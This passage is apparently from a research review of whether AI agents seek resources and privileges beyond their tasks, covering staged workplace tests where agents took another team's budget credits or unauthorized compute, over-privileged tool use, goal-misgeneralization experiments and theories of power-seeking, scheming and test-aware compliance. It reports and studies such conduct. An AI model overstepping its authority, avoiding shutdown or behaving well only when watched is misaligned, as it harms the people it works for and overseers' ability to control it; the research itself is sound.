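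The agents' behavior before taking shortcuts also looks instrumental. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models review the actions and written messages in all 86 cases. The review supported classifying 83 of them as shortcuts aimed at the task. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 78 it explicitly connected the shortcut to the task. The other three cases were probably false alarms, including both cases attributed to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing those two would lower the number of cases with a blocked route from 37 to 35.

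The reviewers looked only at runs that the program had flagged, so they could not find shortcuts it had missed. Human judges have not validated the reviewers' classifications. An agent's explanation may also differ from what caused its behaviour, though the order of its actions is stronger evidence.

### Budget, compute and memory

Four of the seven tasks involve resources an agent could take or keep. The other three mostly involve avoiding a pause or shutdown. The web page for *Instrumental Choices* gives the number of shortcuts in each task, out of 240 runs.

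| Task | What the shortcut provides | Shortcuts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a cloud service within budget | Another team's credits | 37 | 15.4% |
| Submitting a computing job | Access to more processors | 4 | 1.7% |
| Handing over support work | Private notes for later sessions | 2 | 0.8% |
| Passing an internal audit | Funds from a restricted reserve | 1 | 0.4% |

The budget task accounts for 37 of the 44 cases, so a single average would not show that the behaviour was concentrated in one task. When the tasks are weighted equally, the rate at which agents sought resources through the shortcut met the 5% threshold in only one of the four.

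The differences also depend on the model. Gemini 3 Flash took the other team's credits in 17 of its 24 attempts at the budget task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for all four cases of unauthorized access to processors. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in any task.

The official procedures and the shortcuts differ in difficulty from task to task, so we can't conclude that agents care more about money than about computing time or memory. In the budget task, one transfer can remove the shortfall immediately. In the memory task, the agent already has an approved way to pass information to the next shift, so private notes may add nothing it needs. A fair comparison would match the resources on the effort needed to get them, the chance of success and the uplift they provide.

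The same experiment shows how much acquisition depends on the agent's alternatives. In a follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, with the official route blocked in each. The models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they could finish acceptably by reporting the blockage, they took one in 4 of 18, and 14 runs ended with an accepted report. The option to report reduces the value of acquiring the resource without changing the resource itself, because the agent no longer needs it to finish.

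But two kinds of instruction also brought the number down to 4 of 18: a general reminder to report obstacles and a statement of the boundary for that particular task. Neither gave the agent another way to complete the task, so the models' response depended on instructions as well as on the chance of finishing. With 18 runs per condition, the follow-up can't establish which intervention works best.

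*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent called ROME, describes a case outside such staged tests. It reports that during reinforcement learning, the agent used training hardware for a purpose that was neither requested nor required by its tasks.

### Powerful tools the task does not need

An agent may also use a permission it already has when a more limited one would do. ToolPrivBench, the benchmark in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, contains 544 scenarios, each with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Any of the six can complete the task alone. For example, an agent might change an employee's manager through the ordinary personnel system or by writing directly to the database.

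That last condition is essential because choosing a more powerful tool is reasonable if the others can't finish the task. Two language models independently judged whether each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then removed scenarios in which a lower-privilege tool was insufficient or the difference in privilege was unclear. An automated check also removed scenarios whose wording made the lower-privilege tools look weak.

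The agent has up to five turns, and its lower-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection. A scenario counts against the agent if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%.

Qwen3-8B's rate of this behaviour was between 58.7% and 72.6% in all eight domains, which include healthcare, education and business. The rate varied more with the kind of excess. It was 87.1% where the more powerful tools skipped checks or approvals, but 37.4% where they affected more people or records than necessary. Agents may therefore treat some unneeded permissions very differently from others.

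Most of the excess came after a failure. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios. It switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single lower-privilege tool, and in 35 after trying two.

Under the four conditions, this is uptake, since the agent has all six tools from the start. ToolPrivBench shows that agents can make heavy use of a permission that would give no uplift if the simpler tools worked as usual. It doesn't show whether an agent would request a higher privilege that it lacked.

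### A preference or a guess about reliability

The errors make it hard to say why agents switch. An agent might prefer powerful tools for their own sake, or it might infer from an error that the ordinary tools are unreliable. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* favours an explanation like the second, that failures make agents uncertain about what the lower-privilege tools can do.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 scenarios with tool errors on eight models, and also ran them without errors on three of those models. When every tool worked, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. With errors, they switched to a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones at rates of 56.6% and 63.4%. An agent choosing its first tool at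 random would pick a higher-privilege one half the time, so both models favoured lower-privilege tools until a tool returned an error.

Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently, with a rate of 12.9% both with and without errors. It often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* reports a higher rate for this model, 55.9%. The rate for DeepSeek-v3.2 also fell, from 31.8% to 18.6%. Differences in how the two teams ran the models may explain the gaps, but the finding that six models exceed 30% is sensitive to such details.

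Switching to a higher-privilege tool is arguably a reasonable guess. In this benchmark, the higher-privilege tools never fail, while every lower-privilege tool fails the first time. An agent that has seen two lower-privilege tools fail has some evidence of a wider fault, which a tool that bypasses the ordinary system might well avoid. Trying the third lower-privilege tool would produce another error.

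The guess is less reasonable when the agent hasn't retried anything. The errors describe temporary faults, a second call to the same tool always succeeds, and the agent has five turns. Retrying once would take little effort and avoid using the extra privilege. Switching after a single error isn't good practice, even if concern about reliability can explain it.

Parkinson and colleagues also labeled each tool with the amount of privilege it carries. Early switching fell significantly on seven of the eight models, and the eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rarely switched early to begin with. Labels showing an irrelevant response time did not reduce early switching on any model. If agents were attracted to privilege, the privilege labels might have made the powerful tools more popular.

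However, the privilege labels often only delayed the switch. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-397B as percentages of scenarios. The late-switching figures are calculated from its published rates. The remaining runs did not finish.

| What the agent receives | Switched early | Switched after trying all three ordinary tools | Finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% |
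| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the agent tried more of the ordinary tools but usually switched in the end. The instruction helped more, perhaps because it also told the agent to retry or to try other tools at the same privilege level first. Because the instruction changed both the stated preference and the advice about what to do after an error, its success doesn't show which mattered.

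The results in the table also depend heavily on the choice of measure. The benchmark's usual rate leaves out late switches to a higher-privilege tool, even though a retry would still have worked. Kimi K2.5 switched early in only 18.0% of scenarios but used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%.

On balance, the results fit the explanation that the models were guessing which tool was more reliable better than they fit a general preference for privileged tools. The Qwen models chose a powerful tool in 6% to 8% of scenarios when there were no errors. This could reflect a weak preference, but it could equally reflect an expectation that direct access works better or a careless reading of the tool descriptions.

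A more precise test would make both kinds of tool equally reliable and tell the agent that any failed call will succeed on a second try. If the agent still switched away from the ordinary tool after a failure, the reason could not be that it expected the tool to fail again. Experimenters could first check that the agent correctly predicts the result of a retry, to make sure it understood the instructions.

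An agent that rarely switches can also complete few tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched early in just 1.5% of scenarios but completed only 19.9% of all scenarios, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the errors. It could have completed more by retrying or by switching. A reward that counts only completion would reinforce whichever of the two the agent happened to try.

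## Testing whether usefulness predicts what agents pursue

A clear preference for a tool or resource would not show where the preference came from. The conjecture about intrinsic pursuit is a claim about training, so testing it requires training several copies of one model on mixtures that differ only in what the resource does for the agent. Comparing finished models can't test it, because they differ in size, pretraining text and much else.

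Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this kind on language-model agents in 2025 or 2026, although a small one would be easy to miss. The nearest evidence comes from simple game-playing agents and from training runs done for other purposes.

### Five versions of the training

Suppose the resource is a manual, and fetching it lowers the agent's reward by 3 points. Five copies of a model train for the same number of episodes, but the manual has a different role in each copy's training.

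| Copy | Episodes where the manual helps | Gain when it helps | Episodes where fetching it pays | Mean uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, small gain | 30% | 10 points | 30% | 3 points |
| Rare, large gain | 30% | 30 points | 30% | 9 points |
| Common, always fetched | 90% | 10 points | 90% | 9 points |
| Common, partly supplied | 90% | 10 points | 30% | 9 points |
| Common, always supplied | 90% | 10 points | 0% | 9 points |

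The two "supplied" copies already have the manual in the project folder in the other episodes where it helps. When the manual can't help, every copy can still fetch it and lose the 3 points.

After training, the experimenters offer each copy the manual on tasks where it is useless and count how often the copy takes it. If mean uplift predicts pursuit, the copy with the rare, small gain should take it least, and the other four should take it about equally often. If breadth predicts pursuit, all three "common" copies should take it more often than the two "rare" ones. If the frequency of rewarded acquisition predicts pursuit, the copy that always had to fetch the manual should take it most, and the copy that always had it supplied should take it least.

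The copy that was always supplied with manuals provides the hardest test of the idea that agents come to value whatever is broadly useful. If that copy fetched useless manuals, past rewards for fetching couldn't explain why.

The size of the reward may matter as well as its frequency. After subtracting the 3 points, fetching the manual wherever doing so gives a net gain adds an average of 0.3 × 27 = 8.1 points per episode for the copy with the rare, large gain, and 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 points for the copy that always fetches. Experimenters should decide in advance whether to use this average gain as a predictor too.

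Several precautions make the counts easier to interpret. All the copies should first get the same short practice at fetching things, because a copy that never learned to fetch would appear to have no preference. The original model, without any of the five kinds of training, provides a baseline. The manual can be the broadly useful resource in half of the runs and a set of notes in the other half, so that any appeal manuals have in themselves cancels out.

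The test should include kinds of task that were not in training. A copy may have learned not to fetch the manual for arithmetic, where it never helped, but learned nothing about whether to fetch it when translating a poem. Deducting more points for fetching the manual during the test would also show how strong the tendency to fetch it is. A copy that stops fetching it at a deduction of 5 points has a weaker tendency than one that still fetches it at 20.

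The reward should depend only on the task's outcome. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant that learns from her choices can't tell whether she enjoys vegetables or eats them for her health. Similarly, a reward learned from human choices could give credit for fetching manuals, and an agent might then fetch useless ones just because it was rewarded for fetching them.

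### Chance matches

A simpler study would skip the retraining and rank several resources by their breadth for an existing agent, then by how often the agent takes each one where it is useless. Four resources can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If breadth were unrelated to pursuit and every order were equally likely, the two rankings would still match perfectly in an average of one study in 24. With five resources, the chance would fall to one in 120.

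A lucky match becomes more likely if the researchers try several predictors. If mean uplift, breadth and rewarded acquisition each give a different ranking, the chance that one of them matches by luck is 3/24, or 12.5%, with four resources and 2.5% with five. Near misses also raise the chance. If a ranking with one neighbouring pair swapped counts as a match, a single predictor succeeds by luck 17% of the time with four resources and 4% of the time with five.

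Even if agents pursue the more useful resources more often than chance would explain, usefulness may not be the cause. Money and computing power might rank high in usefulness because they help with many tasks, and high in pursuit because people in the pretraining text want them. Retraining avoids this problem because the experimenters decide which resource is broadly useful.

Results from a small number of retraining runs can also mislead, because runs with the same settings can turn out differently. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B three times with different random seeds. On the same 206 tasks, the three trained models safely completed 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% of attempts. A gap of that size between two training mixtures would be weak evidence of a real difference if each mixture had only one run.

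If two mixtures have the same effect and each gets three runs, the chance that all three runs from the first come out above all three from the second is 1 in 20. With four runs each, it is 1 in 70. Testing five mixtures with four runs each would take 20 training runs, which is feasible with a small model. Each of Tu and Tu's runs consisted of 12,000 task attempts, and the main run used two high-end consumer graphics cards.

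### Spare keys and shields

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that collected more keys than it could use. Each key could open one chest, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward.

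That is intrinsic pursuit of a resource that was useful throughout training, but Langosco and colleagues trained on only one ratio of keys to chests, so their experiment can't show how pursuit changes with breadth. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a version of the game that could. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that wants keys can barely be distinguished from one that wants chests. In most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the two can be told apart because the key collector makes long detours. Training several agents with different shares of these 10-key levels would vary how often a spare key is useless.

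In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level during training learned to run to the end, and generally ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this mistake. If resources work the same way, an agent whose manual helps in 90% of training will see more than enough exceptions to learn when not to fetch it.

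A maze game gave a less reassuring result. The agent had learned to look for cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. One plausible reason is that heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, while running past a coin lost the whole reward. This would fit the earlier calculation, in which the pressure to discriminate depends on how much the agent loses by a mistake as well as on how often it makes one.

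Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, came closer to varying breadth. Their agents gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught them. They could also pick up shields, which earned no points themselves but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present. Others trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, long enough for the agent to destroy all the monsters and have no more use for shields.

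In 200-step tests, the agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. The agents trained on longer episodes behaved almost identically to each other, picking up shields at about the rate of a randomly moving agent once the monsters were gone. So an agent kept pursuing useless shields if they had been useful for nearly all of its training, but not if its training had included enough time when they were useless.

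This is the best evidence for the conjecture, but it differs from the experiment with the manual in three ways. Varying the episode length changed other things besides the share of time in which shields helped. The agent also had to fetch shields in every version of the training, so breadth and rewarded acquisition rose and fell together. Finally, a world without monsters was almost entirely new to the agent trained on short episodes, whereas a language model has already learned a good deal about situations it was never trained to act in.

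### Language models that take what they don't need

Shah and colleagues also found a language model asking for information it already had. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues, each showing how to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3, by asking the user for their values. The model also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?"

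The prompt had told the model to give the answer once it knew all the values, so the question was unnecessary. But the experiment involved no reinforcement learning, and the model could have been copying the pattern of asking before answering from the examples in its prompt. An easy extension would be to vary how many of the ten examples need no question.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested whether a useless key attracts agents in two grid worlds. One had a key but no door. The other had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. Because the routes were equally short, even a very slight attraction to the key, or a vague expectation that keys are useful, would be enough to make an agent prefer the route with the key. Neither test changed the agent's training.

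Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found the opposite in workplace tasks, where agents took a permitted but useless shortcut in only one of 210 runs. They too compared finished models, so their results don't show how training affected the tendency.

### Training with some of the tools missing

Yu and colleagues varied access to resources during training. In one experiment with MLToolBench, their suite of diagnostic tools, they withheld a random 20% of the tools from the start of each training episode until its end. All the tools were available in the tests. The table compares success rates after training with all the tools and after training with some missing.

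| Model | Familiar tasks: all tools → 20% missing | New tasks: all tools → 20% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 69.2% → 58% | 48% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.4% → 50% | 36% → 31% |

The larger model's drop of 11.2 points on familiar tasks is about 2.6 standard errors if the test runs are independent. Its 12-point drop on new tasks could be due to chance, since there were only 100 runs per condition, and both of the smaller model's drops could also be due to chance. All the comparisons also depend on single training runs.

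These results concern competence. An agent that practises less with a tool probably learns less about using it, whether or not it would pursue the tool. The agent couldn't obtain the missing tools during training, and the tests never offered it a useless tool.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues comes a little closer to showing calls made out of habit. A version of the larger model trained with a reward for the outcome alone averaged nine diagnostic calls per run, but blanking out the result of one randomly chosen call lowered its success rate only from 48.0% to 46.4%. The version trained with extra feedback on each tool call averaged 11 calls, and the same change lowered its success rate from 69.2% to 54.4%.

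Perhaps the model trained on outcomes kept making calls that no longer helped it much. But the experimenters blanked only one result, and the agent could have got the same information from its other calls. Blanking every result would test this better.

### Training against excess privilege

Developers can also train agents directly to take less. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* describes a two-stage method for reducing unnecessary use of powerful tools. The model first imitates 1,994 examples of careful tool use, then is trained with reinforcement learning. It earns a reward of 1 for finishing with ordinary tools alone, 0.3 for using a higher-privilege tool after trying all the ordinary ones, and −1 for using a higher-privilege tool sooner. Small adjustments discourage long responses.

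Tu and Tu trained their model to complete terminal and software-service tasks without exceeding the authority each task required. The reward depended mostly on succeeding and on gathering evidence for the answer, with penalties for using excess authority and for actions the environment had to block. The table shows how often models overreached before and after each kind of training. For ToolPrivBench, the rates show how often models used a higher-privilege tool too early.

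| Training | Model | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege-aware training | Qwen3-8B | ToolPrivBench | 64.9% | 27.0% |
| Task-conditioned training | Qwen3.5-4B | Its own held-out tasks | 4.56% | 0.79% |
| Task-conditioned training | Qwen3.5-4B | ToolPrivBench | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| 400 further tasks | The same model | ToolPrivBench | 45.0% | 38.1% |
| General safety training | Ministral-8B | ToolPrivBench | 68.8% | 62.5% |
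| General safety training | Qwen2.5-7B | ToolPrivBench | 50.4% | 60.7% |

After privilege-aware training, Qwen3-4B also had a rate of 39.7%, and a version that reasons before acting had a rate of 18.9%. So training can change which tools agents choose, and it did so with little loss of general ability. General safety training made both models tested far more likely to refuse harmful requests, but one of them used powerful tools too early more often than before.

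The drop for Qwen3-8B could mean that the model learned to retry failed tools, rather than that it lost a preference for privilege. The tools failed in the same way in training as in the benchmark, so learning to retry would be enough to produce the same improvement.

Tu and Tu's results are more informative about how far such training carries over. Training raised the rate of safe completion on their held-out tasks from 64.4% to 98.5%, mostly because the model finished more of them. On families of tasks that were absent from training, the trained model succeeded safely in all 1,020 attempts and the original in 689. But the same training made no measurable difference on ToolPrivBench, which has a different format and mostly tests recovery from errors.

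Adding an instruction to use the least privilege restored some of the difference between the models. It lowered the ToolPrivBench rate to 41.2% for the original model, 37.9% for the trained one, and 26.7% after the 400 further tasks, half of which imitated the benchmark's style. Tu and Tu suggest that in unfamiliar settings the trained model needs explicit instructions to apply what it learned. If restraint depends this much on the setting, a habit of acquiring resources may too. However, the evidence comes from one small model and the best of three training runs.

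### What each theory expects

Krakovna and Kramar give the most formal argument that power-seeking survives training. They build on a theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which covers agents whose choices need not be optimal. Their proof starts with any learned goal that would lead the agent to accept shutdown in a new situation. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for one of the *n* states that the agent could otherwise keep returning to, a patient agent will avoid shutdown. The agent never visited either state in training, so the new goal fits the training data equally well. Each goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown therefore has *n* counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown.

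The number *n* depends on the options available in the new situation, not on what was useful in training. On this argument, an agent trained on any of the five mixtures might seek computing time that keeps its options open. The argument gives no reason to expect the agent to fetch a manual that adds no options. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues offer even the step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources as a conjecture, without an extended argument.

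Krakovna and Kramar's idea of training-compatible goals is more useful for this experiment than the theorem. A goal is compatible with training only if it would have produced the same actions the agent took in training. Simply wanting to have the manual fails this condition once the agent reliably declines it in the 10% of episodes where it is useless. But the agent could still want the manual for everything except arithmetic, so the test needs new kinds of task.

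Mallen and Shlegeris use the behavioral selection model to consider which patterns of thinking would cause themselves to survive training. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of pattern that would behave the same way during training and could survive it equally well. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. A schemer wants that influence as a means to some long-term goal. A kludge is a collection of separate aims that happened to correlate with success in training.

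A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge should behave differently when the manual is useless. A fitness-seeker would leave it alone unless it expected to be rewarded for taking it. A schemer would take only resources that could serve its long-term goal, so it should ignore a manual that disappears at the end of the episode. A kludge might have fetching manuals as one of its aims and keep fetching them. In this model, an aim survives by causing reward, so agents' pursuit of a resource should depend more on whether acquiring it was rewarded than on how many tasks it helps with. According to the post, though, the model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which might matter more than selection.

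What agents pursue may instead be explained by pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters from text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, how strongly an agent pursues resources might depend on what such a character would do. All five copies would then behave much like the original model, and renaming the manual "treasure" might affect their behavior more than changing the mixture.

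If agents instead learn skills tied to particular contexts, as Tu and Tu's results suggest, copies should decline a useless manual when the task looks like one from training where it was also useless. On unfamiliar tasks, they should fetch it mainly when the task resembles those where it used to help. Changing the task's wording or layout should then change whether they fetch the manual, even if it remains just as useful.

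Penalties could also hide an effect of usefulness. Agents punished for taking too much may leave a resource alone even if it helped them throughout training. Researchers could test this by training a sixth copy on the same mixture as the copy that always fetches, but deducting 10 points instead of 3 whenever it takes a useless manual. If the sixth copy takes fewer useless manuals, predictions based on usefulness alone will overestimate how much agents trained with such penalties pursue resources.

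Ngo and colleagues argue that a capable agent with unwanted goals would behave as its supervisors prefer as long as it expected them to penalize anything else. Such an agent might turn down a useless resource because the offer looked like a test, which would also make a low count misleading. The small models that make 20 training runs affordable probably can't do this, but the same count from a leading model would be harder to trust. Experimenters could check whether the agent declines the resource as often when the test is hidden in ordinary work as when it is obvious.
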